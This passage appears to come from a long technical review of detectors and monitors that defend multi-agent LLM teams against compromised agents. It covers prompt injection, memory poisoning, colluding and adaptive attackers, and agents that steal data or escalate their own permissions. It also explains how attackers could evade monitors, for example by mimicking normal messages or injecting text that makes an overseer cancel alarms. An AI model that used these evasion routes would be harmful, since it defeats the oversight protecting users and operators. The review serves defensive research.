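The tests mainly used teams of four agents, with 100 questions from each dataset, and each test was repeated three times. The table gives the accuracy of final answers when one GPT-4o agent was compromised in the first round. DyLAN, an earlier method, selects the most useful agents during a run and stops once they agree, but it does not look for attackers.

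| Method | MMLU | MATH (competition problems) | FEVER (fact checking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain debate | 70.2% | 45.2% | 22.2% |
| DyLAN | 80.1% | 70.3% | 37.3% |
| GUARDIAN, current round only | 80.5% | 71.3% | 38.5% |
| GUARDIAN, all rounds | 81.5% | 72.1% | 39.4% |

The improvement is large over plain debate but about two points over DyLAN, which could be chance with 100 questions. Tracking the conversation over time added about one more point, but using this history lowered accuracy in larger teams. When GPT-3.5-turbo agents made honest errors on the MATH problems, the full version's accuracy fell from 56% with four agents to 46% with seven, while the version without history rose from 49% to 53%.

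Between 8% and 31% of the agents GUARDIAN removed were not faulty, depending on the dataset and the type of fault. Zhou and colleagues also report a "detection rate" of 67% to 95%. This is the share of rounds in which the removed agent was faulty, with more weight on early rounds, so it is closer to the share of alarms that are correct than to the share of faulty agents caught. They argue that a team can tolerate the mistakes because its agents duplicate one another's work and GUARDIAN removes only one per round. Removal can also save money, since a smaller team makes fewer calls to the model. On MMLU, with corrupted messages between agents, GUARDIAN took 19 seconds per question, compared with 29 for plain debate.

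GUARDIAN continues training during the conversation, after deleting what it flagged in earlier rounds. If it misses an attacker in the first round, it then trains on the attacker's messages as examples of normal behavior, as with the contaminated training data discussed earlier.

### An attack the detector has not seen

G-Safeguard's near-perfect scores come from tests on the type of attack it was trained on. Miao and colleagues also trained it on prompt injection and tested it on memory attacks, using CSQA questions for both.

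| Network | G-Safeguard, trained on memory attacks | G-Safeguard, trained on prompt injection | BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Tree | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Star | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Random | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

The supervised detector had apparently learned to recognize one attack rather than compromised agents in general. BlindGuard had not been trained on any attack, so it could not overfit to one, and it ranked agents about as well as before. This is the best evidence in these papers for choosing anomaly detection over supervised training, but it covers only one change of attack on one set of questions, and it comes from BlindGuard's developers. BlindGuard's better ranking also didn't always lead to fewer bad outputs from the team. In the random network, 13.3% of outputs were bad with either detector.

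A developer who expects both known and new attacks could run the two kinds of detector together, but their false alarms would add up.

### Three suspects in every run

In BlindGuard's main tests, exactly three agents are compromised, and the detector isolates the three with the highest scores. XG-Guard's tests use the same rule. The detector therefore has to rank the agents by suspicion, but never has to determine whether any are compromised. Because it always isolates three agents, it also isolates an honest agent for each attacker it misses. For example, if it finds two of the three attackers in a team of eight, it leaves one attacker active and isolates one honest agent.

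The rule seems to affect the published AUROCs as well. Every AUROC for BlindGuard in its main comparison is a multiple of 1/225, which is what 60 runs with eight agents would give if Miao and colleagues calculated AUROC from the three removals instead of the full ranking. They say they fixed the number of removals partly to calculate AUROC consistently. If they used this method, an AUROC of 0.80 means that the detector isolated 75% of the compromised agents and 15% of the honest ones.

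On a clean run, the same rule would isolate three honest agents, or 37.5% of a team of eight, so the false-alarm rate per run would be 100%. Miao and colleagues say they used a fixed number because some of the older detectors in the comparison rate nearly every agent as anomalous, and a threshold would let them shut down all communication. A fixed number makes the comparison fairer, but an operator doesn't know in advance how many agents an attacker has reached.

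Miao and colleagues did test BlindGuard without an attack. On one set of CSQA questions, the team's accuracy was 90.0% without a defence. With BlindGuard, it stayed at 90.0% in three network shapes and was 88.3% in the random network. On another set, accuracy was 100% in every case. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 60 questions, where one answer changes the result by 1.7 points, so small losses could have gone unnoticed. Still, false alarms did little damage here, probably because every agent was answering the same multiple-choice question, and five agents would usually reach the same majority answer as eight.

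They also replaced the fixed number with a threshold of 0.5 on the anomaly score, which was presumably rescaled, since the printed formula usually gives negative values. The table shows the share of bad outputs after three rounds.

| Network | Prompt injection: undefended | Top three | Threshold | Memory attack: undefended | Top three | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 42% | 24% | 22% | 27% | 7% | 7% |
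| Tree | 33% | 24% | 24% | 21% | 8% | 7% |
| Star | 50% | 22% | 27% | 27% | 9% | 16% |
| Random | 42% | 30% | 29% | 24% | 9% | 15% |

The threshold works about as well in the chain and the tree, but against memory attacks in the other two shapes it loses roughly a third of the benefit. BlindGuard can therefore operate without knowing the number of attackers. However, these runs all contain attacks, so they don't measure how many honest agents the threshold would isolate when there is no attack, which the base-rate argument suggests is the number an operator needs most.

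### How much a poor detector achieves

Cutting links slows the spread of an error even if the detector picks the wrong agents. In the chain with prompt injection on CSQA, Miao and colleagues also tested DOMINANT, an older graph detector. Its AUROC of 0.47 was slightly worse than guessing, yet it reduced bad outputs from 42% to 30%. BlindGuard, with an AUROC of 0.80, reduced them to 24%. DOMINANT thus achieved about two thirds of BlindGuard's reduction even though it couldn't tell attackers from honest agents. In one run on the star network, BlindGuard wrongly isolated the honest agent at the centre. This stopped the attack because every message between the other agents had to pass through the centre.

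Poor detection can make an attack more harmful. In the tests by Pan and colleagues, DOMINANT had an AUROC of 0.33 against memory attacks in the chain, and bad outputs rose from 21% without a defence to 41% with it. With TAM, another older detector, they rose to 38%. Miao and colleagues had tested TAM under nominally the same conditions and found a reduction from 27% to 13%, with a similar AUROC. Three researchers worked on both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the contradiction. Given these conflicting results, differences of a few points between detectors deserve little weight until outside groups reproduce them.

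A control that isolates three agents at random would settle how much of the benefit comes from detection. Neither comparison includes one.

### Attackers who cooperate or adapt

Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard against compromised agents that collude to mislead the detector. After three rounds in the chain, star and random networks, 31% to 36% of outputs were bad without a defence, compared with 17% to 19% with BlindGuard. G-Safeguard did almost as well, at about 20%.

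They also tested an adaptive attacker who tries to make harmful replies resemble honest ones. BlindGuard's AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.84, compared with 0.75 to 0.86 against the ordinary attack. After three rounds, 21% to 28% of outputs were bad, compared with 22% to 30% under the ordinary attack.

The adaptive attack may have had so little effect because the detector is robust, or because the attack was weak. Miao and colleagues call it simple. It followed one fixed strategy and did not search for messages that score low, which a determined attacker with a copy of the detector could do. They also don't report how the attack performed without the defense, so it might have been less persuasive to begin with. Kazari and colleagues ran a harder test by training attackers against their own detector. In one task, these attackers did full damage and mostly escaped detection.

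The failures that Miao and colleagues describe suggest how a better attacker could evade BlindGuard. When agents discussed whether a pupil would have to hand in homework, BlindGuard missed malicious agents whose replies stayed on topic and sounded reasonable. It also flagged honest agents that reasoned in an unusual format or added their own assumptions. It made both errors because it scores how closely messages resemble normal ones, not whether they are true. The first error is an example of what Wagner and Soto call mimicry. Miao and colleagues concede that their method may not be enough against messages crafted to stay close to normal ones.

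Work from 2026 on the failures of embedding-based defences finds that similarity between text vectors is an unreliable guide to whether a message is safe. It proposes using the model's confidence, which an operator can estimate from the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote. An attacker who controls only the wording of a message has less direct control over these probabilities. But a model can be confident and wrong, an honest agent may have good reason to be unsure, and some providers don't reveal the probabilities.

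### Agents with different jobs

In nearly all these experiments, every agent answers the same question, so a compromised agent contradicts its peers. In the travel team, each agent has a different job, so their messages always differ, even when no agent is compromised. A detector that compares agents with one another could therefore flag the payment agent just because its job is different. Comparing each agent with its own past messages would avoid this, but none of the four detectors is designed to do so.

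Wang and colleagues tested something closer to such teams by giving agents different roles in CAMEL, a framework for role-playing agents. G-Safeguard identified attackers with over 80% accuracy, but the agents were still discussing CSQA and MMLU questions, on which they could disagree.

Isolating an agent also does more harm when the agents have different jobs. If a detector wrongly cuts off one of eight agents answering a quiz, seven answers remain, but if it cuts off the travel team's reader, no agent is left to look up hotels.

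The false payee would probably get past all four detectors in any case. Replacing one account number with another barely changes the meaning of the reader's summary, so its text vector hardly changes. XG-Guard looks at single words, but a thief's account number looks no more unusual than a hotel's. No other agent has seen the hotel's page, so none writes anything that conflicts with the false number. To detect the switch, a detector would need a record of what the agents did, showing where the number came from and where the money goes.

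## Experiments with detectors that read actions, logs and internal activations

A log of the travel team's actions would contain a payment to an account the team had never used. Much of the log would still look normal, because the team read a page, planned, paid and checked in its usual order. Whether a detector flags the false payee therefore depends on which part of the log it uses.

| Record | What the false payee changes | What stays normal |
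|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The account number in the payment | The tools and their order |
| System measurements, such as running time and token counts | Perhaps a few tokens in the reader's summary | Nearly everything else |
| Activations | Possibly the reader's, while it follows the hidden instruction | Probably those of the other three agents, which do their usual work |

Other attacks leave different signs. If a planted instruction made the reader agent follow links in a loop, its summaries might seem normal while its running time, tool calls and token use multiplied.

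### Timing, token counts and text

In *LumiMAS*, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025) built a three-layer monitor that combines several of these records. They presented it at the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems in 2026.

The logging layer records when the application and each agent start and finish, as well as every language model call, tool call and error. The detection layer contains three neural networks, each of which compresses its input and scores a run by how badly it reconstructs that input, as GUARDIAN does. The first takes 35 measurements of each agent's work, including running time, tokens, failed tool calls and repeated actions. The second takes a text vector of each language model output, and the third takes the compressed versions from the first two. In the explanation layer, a language model reads the log of a flagged run and classifies it as one of five kinds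 of failure or as harmless. A second language model then identifies the agent where the fault began.

Solomon and colleagues tested the monitor on seven applications: two versions of a travel planner, a story writer, a team that writes Instagram posts, a team that analyses house inspections, and two question-answering teams designed to provoke hallucinations (invented content) and bias. They collected more than 2,000 harmless runs of each application, and each test used 100 harmless runs and 100 failed ones. The table gives results for teams of GPT-4o-mini agents on one software platform. Each cell shows the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate. The last column shows results for a GPT-4o judge that read each agent's input and output.

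| Failure | Measurements | Text | Combined | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 64%, 13% | 63%, 20% | 65%, 12% | 21%, 6% |
| Bias | 63%, 46% | 67%, 44% | 65%, 33% | 93%, 11% |
| Direct prompt injection | 83%, 40% | 86%, 23% | 84%, 24% | 90%, 49% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 97%, 9% | 91%, 9% | 94%, 6% | 97%, 87% |
| Memory poisoning | 80%, 75% | 71%, 28% | 61%, 65% | 89%, 30% |

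All three detectors did well against indirect injection, but the attack was easy to see in a log. A malicious website lured an agent into following one deceptive link after another, which exhausted the system. An older detector that looks only at the order of logged events caught 97% of these runs with 5% false alarms. In the tests with direct injections, it flagged 72% of harmless runs. The false payee is also an indirect injection, but it creates no loop, so these results are weak evidence of how well the detectors would catch it.

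The direct injections show the same difference. One injection forced an agent to write in a format the software couldn't read, so the agent kept working and using tokens. The measurement detector caught every run of this kind. Another injection planted a backdoor, an instruction that takes effect only for an agent with a particular name. The measurement detector caught 58% of those runs while flagging 40% of harmless ones, which is not much better than guessing. The text detector caught 68% and flagged 23% of harmless ones.

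Combining the two kinds of evidence doesn't always help. In the memory poisoning test, the combined detector flagged harmless runs slightly more often than poisoned ones. When Solomon and colleagues merged the measurements and text before compressing them, detection rose to 82% and false alarms fell to 38%. But the same change raised false alarms in the hallucination test from 12% to 33%. The results also depend on the underlying model. With o3-mini agents, measurements became the better evidence of bias, with 76% detection and 15% false alarms, compared with 58% and 41% for text.

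Averaged over all the failures, counting each of the three direct injections separately, the false-alarm rate was 27% for the combined detector, 25% for the text detector and 40% for the GPT-4o judge. All these rates are far too high for most uses when attacks are rare. The detectors' rates may be high partly because Solomon and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 score on a validation set in which half the runs had failed. With so many failures, a threshold can give the best F1 score while producing more false alarms than an operator would accept. The detectors also depended partly on known attacks, because their thresholds were chosen using examples of failure, even though their networks learned only from harmless runs.

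The combined detector scored a log in about 0.06 seconds, compared with more than eight seconds for the fastest language-model judge. The detector is fast enough to check a payment before it goes out, provided the measurements it needs are available by then. Some, such as an agent's total running time and the length of its final output, are available only after the agent has finished.

### A classifier that clears false alarms

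The classifier in the explanation layer reduced false alarms by about 60% on average. A reduction of that size would lower the combined detector's average false alarm rate from 27% to about 11%.

The classifier removed about 60% of the detector's false alarms, whereas in a separate test it recognised 95% of harmless logs. The comparison is rough, but it fits the earlier warning that harmless runs which look suspicious to one reviewer tend to look suspicious to the next. Like any second check, the classifier may also clear real failures, which could then reach the user.

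When the classifier did recognise a problem, it often got the cause wrong. It tended to label attacks as hallucinations because, according to Solomon and colleagues, both make an agent's output disagree with its input. In the travel team, an operator who believed that the reader had invented an account number might respond to a correct alarm by running the booking again, and the reader would open the same hotel page. The second language model, which looks for the agent at fault, traced attacks better than judges that examined each agent separately, though it was slightly worse at tracing hallucinations and bias.

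Fixed failure types also don't cover new kinds of failure. Solomon and colleagues tried having the model generate a free-text description of each failure instead. The descriptions were relevant but inconsistent. Similar cases of bias were given different names, which would make it harder for an operator to count them or set a standard response.

Changes to the application affected the detector more than changes of wording. When Solomon and colleagues rephrased one agent's description in the travel planner, the false-alarm rate rose from 25% to 27%. When they gave the agents a new weather tool, it rose to 89%. The detector correctly flagged the behaviour as new, but alarms about harmless weather lookups don't help the user. Retraining takes only about an hour on an ordinary processor, but collecting another 2,000 harmless runs with the new tool could take much longer, and the team would have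 a poor detector in the meantime.

### The order of tool calls

A weather tool would cause less trouble if the detector knew where in the workflow it belonged. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, tried to learn such an order from past runs. Their detector reads the log of a gateway, a server that all tool calls pass through, so it needs neither the agent's instructions nor its reasoning. It works in four steps:

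1. It gives each tool a level according to how early the tool appears in harmless runs. Tools that appear in either order share a level.
2. It splits each run into short chains that move down through the levels.
3. A language model summarises the conditions under which each chain normally occurs.
4. For a new run, the detector first checks whether it has seen each chain before. If it has, a language model checks whether the usual conditions hold.

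One of the test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up the symptoms, asks which departments to recommend, and fetches a checklist from each. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may contact these departments in either order. The detector therefore puts both departments at the same level and splits the run into two chains, one ending in each department. From runs in which knee pain and arm pain led to orthopaedics, it forms the rule that either symptom can lead to that department.

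If the agent fetched a checklist before looking up the symptoms, the run would fail the check on order. If it sent a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat department, the run would fail the check on conditions, even though the steps were in the normal order.

Liu and colleagues built a dataset from this agent and from one that handles a car manufacturer's purchase requests. The dataset has 1,300 harmless runs and 300 abnormal ones for each agent. Half the abnormal runs contain new sequences of tool calls, mostly caused by improper requests or malicious tool responses. The other half follow a familiar sequence but have the wrong content, such as recommending psychiatry for back pain. The table compares the language model DeepSeek-V3 on its own with the same model inside TraceAegis. The false alarm figures are calculated from the published precision and accuracy.

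| | DeepSeek-V3 alone | TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic: new sequences missed, of 150 | 30 | 9 |
| Clinic: wrong content missed, of 150 | 37 | 2 |
| Clinic: false alarms, of 300 | 15 | 10 |
| Purchasing: new sequences missed, of 150 | 7 | 0 |
| Purchasing: wrong content missed, of 150 | 66 | 20 |
| Purchasing: false alarms, of 300 | 12 | 21 |

In the clinic, the learned rules reduced both missed anomalies and false alarms. In purchasing, they caught many more abnormal runs but raised more false alarms. Accuracy still depends on the quality of the language model. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, TraceAegis missed 86 of the 150 purchase requests with wrong content and flagged about 65 of 300 harmless ones.

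Splitting runs into chains produced most of the benefit. Without this step, the DeepSeek-V3 version's F1 score fell from 0.97 to 0.76, because the summaries mixed the conditions for several departments into one rule. Removing the rules about conditions lowered the score only to 0.91.

Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis during a security exercise at a technology company, on an agent that looks for vulnerabilities in software. The agent normally collects background information, prepares it, analyses the code, verifies its findings and writes a report. In one attack, a planted configuration file made it write the report before verifying anything. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 runs with abnormal sequences. The exercise provides better evidence than a constructed dataset, but Liu and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for it. Their method is also well suited to this agent because its workflow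 is fixed. A travel-planning agent that chose a new order of steps for every trip would produce many harmless sequences that the detector had never seen.

The false payee would pass the check on order and probably the check on conditions too. The payment goes to the account number on the hotel's page, so the two tool calls are consistent. The comparison is also lenient, because two groups of conditions match if at least one item in the first resembles one in the second. The groups could therefore match on a correct hotel name even if the account number is false.

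### Nodes, edges and paths

SentinelAgent, by He and colleagues, relies more on a language model's judgement and less on past runs. It examines the graph of agents, tools and messages at three levels.

At each node, the system checks whether an agent or tool is keeping to its role. If the travel team's reader tried to make a payment, this check should raise an alarm. At each edge, the system checks what one agent sends to another for problems such as hidden instructions or an unauthorised change to the task. It also compares whole paths with a library of known attack routes. If a path looks suspicious but its nodes and edges seemed normal, the system rechecks them against a stricter standard. If it still finds nothing, it refers the case to a person.

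The overseer starts with no record of past behaviour. A language model reads the description of the agents and tools, then proposes which behaviour is normal and which routes an attacker might use. Security experts correct its proposals. He et al. considered treating every unpredicted path as an attack but expected this to cause too many false alarms.

Two case studies support the method. One uses an email assistant in which agents sort, summarise and answer messages. In the first attack, a crafted email makes the assistant send false information in the user's name. In the second, it makes the assistant look up and reveal details of the user's calendar. The assistant also answers some honest emails without asking the user, so the overseer could not identify an attack from the route through the system alone. It also had to check the content and recipient of the reply and the information requested.

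The other case study uses Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of agents from Microsoft. An attacker hides malicious code in a request for a summary, and the agent that executes code runs it. He and colleagues report that their overseer detected the attacks in both systems and traced how they spread. They give no detection or false-alarm rates, so the case studies show that the checks can work on attacks the researchers prepared, but not how often they would work elsewhere.

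The false payee example shows why the missing false-alarm rate matters. The account number passes from an outside page through the reader and planner to the payment agent, which looks like an attack route. If hotels normally publish their account numbers, honest bookings follow the same route, and an overseer that stopped every such payment would catch the thief but make the service nearly useless.

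### Alarms that come in time

Felicia and colleagues designed *StepShield* to measure when a detector responds, because even a correct alarm may come too late. It contains 9,429 runs of coding agents, based on 127 patterns from incidents the researchers had observed and from public records of attacks and AI failures. GPT-4o and Claude 3 wrote the runs in pairs, in which one agent completes a task faithfully and the other departs from it. Reviewers then marked the first harmful step. The main test used 108 harmful and 108 harmless runs based on patterns not used to develop the detectors.

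The early intervention rate is the share of detected harmful runs in which the first alarm comes at the first harmful step or up to three steps later. Suppose five runs all turn harmful at step 7. A detector raises its first alarms at steps 5, 7, 9 and 12 in four of them and raises none in the fifth, so its detection rate is 80%. Only the alarms at steps 7 and 9 count as early, because nothing harmful had happened by step 5 and step 12 is too late. The early intervention rate is therefore 2/4, or 50%, although the detector caught only 40% of all five harmful runs at a useful time.

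| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Early intervention rate | Caught early, of all harmful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86% | 78% | 23% | 20% |
| 23 types of behavioural constraint | 24% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| Language-model judge | 95% | 6% | 89% | 85% |
| Text patterns, then judge in uncertain cases | 76% | 44% | 40% | 30% |

The text patterns flagged 86% of harmful runs but also 78% of harmless ones, so they did little to distinguish the two. On average, their first alarm came five steps before the agent did anything wrong. A pattern for commands that delete files, for instance, would match routine cleanup as well as sabotage.

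Felicia and colleagues calculate that alarms at random steps would have an early intervention rate of 24%, about the same as the patterns' rate. The formula in their paper gives at least 31% for a run of average length, so the exact comparison is uncertain, but the patterns do no better than chance by either figure.

The patterns and the judge together had a lower detection rate than either one alone. The patterns could mark a step as safe as well as flag it, and the judge never saw the steps marked safe.

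The judge performed worst on some of the harms users might fear most. Its early intervention rate was 100% for destructive actions, but 78% for data theft and 72% for agents that gave themselves extra permissions. Each category had only about 18 harmful runs, so these figures are imprecise.

A three-step window is reasonable when an agent keeps misusing a computer, but even a one-step delay can be too long if the agent sends a deposit or a password in that step. The judge's median delay, however, was zero steps, and because it examined each proposed action before the agent carried it out, it could have blocked the first harmful action in many cases.

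It is unclear how well the judge would do with a travel team, because the runs came from single coding agents and their text was cleaner than real logs. In a team, the first harmful step may also be hard to define. One reviewer might choose the step where the reader agent copied the false number, and another the step where the payment agent used it. By the second definition, an alarm about the reader agent would count as premature, even though it gave the team its best chance to prevent the loss.

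### Inside the model

An agent's activations might give an earlier warning, before the agent writes anything. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, introduced AcMAS, a detector that reads these activations. They build on earlier work reporting that a compromised model's activations deviate systematically from normal, and reason that this deviation comes before any visible change in behaviour.

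For each reply, the detector takes the activations in the model's last layer at the last token. It treats them as a vector h. To describe normal behaviour, it scales the vectors from harmless runs to length 1 and averages them. If μ is that average, the anomaly score is

δ = 1 − (h / ‖h‖) · μ,

where the dot multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. The score is low when h points in roughly the usual direction.

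Suppose that normal replies have the two-dimensional vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Their average is (0.9, 0.3), and each of them scores 0.10. A new reply with the vector (0, 1) scores 0.70, and one with (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.22. A threshold of 0.15 flags both new replies, while a threshold of 0.30 flags only the first. The lower threshold raises a false alarm if the second reply came from an honest agent with an unusual task, and the higher threshold misses an attack if the reply was a subtle one. Xu and colleagues choose the threshold on validation data to balance these two errors, so their detector, like the LumiMAS detector, needs examples of attacks even though it learns what is normal without them.

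AcMAS scores one agent at a time, so it doesn't need a message graph or a shared sequence of rounds. Xu and colleagues compared it with graph-based detectors that read messages. When all agents worked in rounds, AcMAS had an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.72 for the graph-based detectors. When agents worked independently, as their tasks became ready, the scores were 0.93 and 0.38. This is a substantial advantage because real teams often work independently.

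However, agents with different jobs, such as a planner and a payment agent, are compared with the same average μ if they use the same underlying model. Xu and colleagues argue that patterns of reasoning stay similar across tasks, and their results with independent agents give this some support. But an agent whose activations during honest work are far from the average could still set off repeated false alarms. Agents with different underlying models need separate averages, because their activations aren't comparable.

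### How much normal behaviour the detector needs

Besides estimating the average, an operator needs enough harmless runs to estimate how often the threshold will raise false alarms. If a detector raises none in n independent harmless runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 runs, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Replies from the same run tend to resemble one another, so they can't substitute for separate runs.

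High F1 scores don't answer this question, because they depend on the share of compromised agents in the test.

BlindGuard compares agents with one another, so its scores reverse once more than half the team is compromised. AcMAS compares them with an average of past behaviour, which an attack on the present team can't change if the average is fixed. Xu and colleagues report F1 scores between 0.92 and 0.97 across tests that varied the model, the team size and the share of compromised agents, which went up to 40%.

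But in teams that work in rounds, the detector can update its average with the replies it has just accepted as normal. The new average is 70% of the old one plus 30% of the latest accepted replies. Suppose an attacker compromises six of eight agents and the detector misses two of them in every round, so that half of the four accepted agents are compromised. After five rounds, about 42% of the average comes from compromised replies, and the attack has begun to look normal to the detector. If only three agents were compromised and the detector missed one in every round, the figure would be about 14%. Updating is therefore most dangerous when an attack is already widespread, and an operator could avoid the problem by keeping the average fixed.

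### Correcting an agent instead of isolating it

AcMAS responds to an alarm by changing the agent's activations. It moves them part of the way towards the normal average:

h̃ = h + λ(μ − h).

With λ = 0.5, the vector (0, 1) in the example becomes (0.45, 0.65), and its score falls from 0.70 to about 0.24. The agent can then keep working. Teams with AcMAS completed 97% of their tasks, compared with 83% for teams using methods that isolate agents, and 3% of attacks succeeded. Correction is especially useful for a team like the travel service, which has only one reader.

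Such a correction could also hide a mistake from the user. If the alarm is false, the system changes an honest agent's reasoning, and the resulting text may show no sign of it. If the alarm is right but the planted text remains in the agent's memory, the agent may need correcting again at its next step. Even after the system changes its activations, a reader agent might ignore further instructions on the hotel page but still report the false account number it found there.

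A message from a compromised agent can shift the activations of the agents that read it, so the agent with the highest anomaly score may be a victim. The first agent to deviate is more likely to be the compromised one than the agent that deviates most.

### Who can read activations

An operator can read activations when it runs the model on its own computers, which is why the tests by Xu and colleagues use open-source models. A company that rents access to a model over the internet usually receives text and perhaps some probabilities, while the provider keeps the activations. The provider could run a detector itself, but it may see only one agent's part of a task. If the travel team's reader and payment agent used models from different providers, neither provider could follow the account number from the page to the bank.

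Tool calls and system measurements are much easier to obtain than a model's internal activations. Liu and colleagues used gateway logs because operators often can't see an agent's instructions or reasoning. For example, a travel company could record its own payment calls even if every model belonged to someone else.

The open models that make this defence possible also help attackers, who could test different wordings on their own copy and keep those that led to the wrong action with nearly normal activations. The F1 scores above may not hold against such an attacker. Raghav's experiment with activations is another reason for caution, because a threshold strict enough for practical use caught only 26% of leaking runs in time.

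### Whether an overseer can be misled

Unlike simpler detectors, language-model overseers are vulnerable to prompt injection themselves, because they have to read hostile text to judge it.

In LumiMAS, the classifier receives its instructions and the raw log in a single prompt. A sentence on the hotel page claiming that the log belongs to an approved test could reach the classifier through the reader's output. The classifier can declare a run harmless, so a successful injection could cancel a correct alarm. One of the judges that Solomon and colleagues used for comparison could search the web and open pages, so it might visit the attacker's page itself.

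He and colleagues exclude this danger by assuming that their overseer can be trusted. The attacks on LumiMAS targeted the working agents, not the classifier. The harmful runs in *StepShield* were meant to look plausible, which is easier than deceiving a particular judge. High detection rates in these experiments are therefore evidence that overseers recognise many harmful actions, but they do not show how often a determined attacker could persuade an overseer not to raise an alarm.

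The risk depends on how much the overseer has in common with the agents it watches. Suppose an injection succeeds against the reader 30% of the time and against the overseer 10% of the time. Both fail in 3% of attempts if the failures are independent, and in 10% if every injection that succeeds against the overseer also succeeds against the reader. Using a different model for the overseer may reduce the overlap, although models from different developers can share weaknesses.

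Separating what the agent and its overseer can read is probably more reliable. An overseer of payments may need only the hotel's name, the amount, the account number and the source of that number. Software can extract these as separate fields and leave out the rest of the page. This leaves little room for hostile instructions, but it also removes context that might have revealed the attack. Detectors that compute a distance from measurements or activations can't follow instructions, though an attacker can still try to keep the distance small.

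The SentinelAgent overseer has privileged access to the system and can intervene in other agents' work, so an attacker who controlled it could do more damage than one who controlled the reader. Limiting its permissions, for example so that it can pause a payment but not make or change one, would make it less useful to an attacker. The operator could also let it add alarms but never cancel those of other detectors. An attacker who misled it would then leave the team no worse protected than without an overseer, but the operator would have to give up the 60% reduction in false alarms that a classifier like the one in LumiMAS can provide.

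## Studies of what false alarms cost

Whether an operator can tolerate more false alarms depends on how much each one disrupts harmless work. If an agent can try again after a block, a false alarm may delay it by a few seconds. The harm can be much greater if the system removes information the agent needed, or asks a question of a user who no longer reads such questions.

### Blocked actions

In *ORBIT*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) built a test platform on which researchers can change the attack, the defence or the arrangement of the agents while keeping everything else the same. Its tasks cover web browsing, desktop use, customer service, programming and the sharing of scarce resources. The programming tasks give the clearest evidence of the harm false alarms do. Several GPT-5.4 agents worked at the same time on reported problems in one codebase, and in the attacked runs a compromised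 agent tried to slip security flaws into the code.

Two of the defences are detectors built on a smaller model, GPT-5 Nano. The monitor gives each message or tool call a suspicion score from 0 to 1, based on that message or call alone. The guardian also reads the same agent's earlier messages. Both block an action when its score reaches a set threshold. The table shows results for 50 tasks at three thresholds.

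| Detector and threshold | Attacks that succeeded | False blocks on harmless tasks | Change in problems solved on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0 | |
| Monitor, 0.5 | 12% | 27 | −3.5 points |
| Monitor, 0.8 | 20% | 10 | +2.5 points |
| Monitor, 0.9 | 30% | 3 | +4.0 points |
| Guardian, 0.5 | 12% | 31 | +2.0 points |
| Guardian, 0.8 | 24% | 5 | −0.5 points |
| Guardian, 0.9 | 32% | 4 | +4.0 points |

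At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 14 of the 50 harmless tasks, or 28%. With so few tasks, the true share could be from about 17% to 42%. The agents still finished every task, because they tried another approach after a block, but they didn't solve every problem within the tasks. They solved 55.5% of the problems without a defence and 52.0% with the monitor. The 95% interval for that change runs from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 2, so the monitor may have made no difference or may have considerably reduced the share of problems solved.

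A low threshold seems better here, because raising the monitor's threshold to 0.9 avoided 24 of the 27 false blocks but let 30% of attacks succeed instead of 12%. False alarms did little harm because, as in BlindGuard's attack-free runs, the other agents could do an isolated agent's work.

That reason doesn't hold everywhere, because a hotel deposit has only one correct account, while a command can be written in many ways. Agents also differ in how well they recover. The weaker Qwen3-235B completed 94.2% of harmless browsing tasks without a defence, 84.6% with the monitor and 82.7% with the guardian. GPT-5.4 showed no such drop. With about 50 tasks per test, Qwen's drop could be due to chance.

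A compromised agent can also try again. If a monitor caught 90% of harmful attempts and its errors were independent, an agent with five attempts would succeed at least once 41% of the time. Hagag and colleagues used fixed attack templates, which they acknowledge probably makes the defences look better than they are.

Despite the false blocks, neither the monitor nor the guardian protected against collusion. When two agents worked together to plant a flaw, 30% of attacks succeeded with or without the monitor, and 34% succeeded with the guardian. Each agent's actions looked harmless on their own, like the prices of the two colluding hotels. The guardian's longer memory didn't help because it keeps a separate history for each agent.

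### Withheld memories

An agent may not detect that a defence has withheld a memory, although it does detect when a monitor blocks its action. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured how defences against memory poisoning affect an agent's answers when nobody attacks. An agent read 150 turns from each of five long conversations, chose what to store in memory, and answered 255 questions. Bhowmik ran each test three times and compared the answers with those of an undefended agent.

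The anomaly detector used the agent's own model, gemini-3.1-flash-lite, to label each turn as suspicious or benign before the agent stored anything from it. It blocked 9 of 2,250 turns, or 0.4%. It blocked the same three turns in every repetition, so the result is effectively three errors in 750 turns, compatible with a true rate of about 0.1% to 1.2%. Even at this low rate, three of the five conversations lost a turn.

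Accuracy rose by 4.7 points, but Bhowmik doesn't count this as a benefit. Blocking a turn changes what the agent stores afterwards, and accuracy in a single conversation moved by up to 9 points even under defences that never blocked anything.

Another defence dropped relevant memories with little measured change in accuracy. It filtered memories when the agent retrieved them, and dropped 169 of 7,650 (2.2%). Because the agent retrieved ten memories for each question, 14.9% of questions lost at least one. Accuracy changed by only +0.6 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +3.8. In a sample of 50 dropped memories, the content justified only 2 of the drops. Another 26 drops removed a memory that was relevant to the question, but only 3 of these turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

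The agent usually had enough other memories to answer correctly. Losing a fact that the agent stored only once may do the user more harm. If the travel team loses the memory that its user can't climb stairs, it can answer most questions about hotels correctly and still book a room on the fourth floor of a building without a lift.

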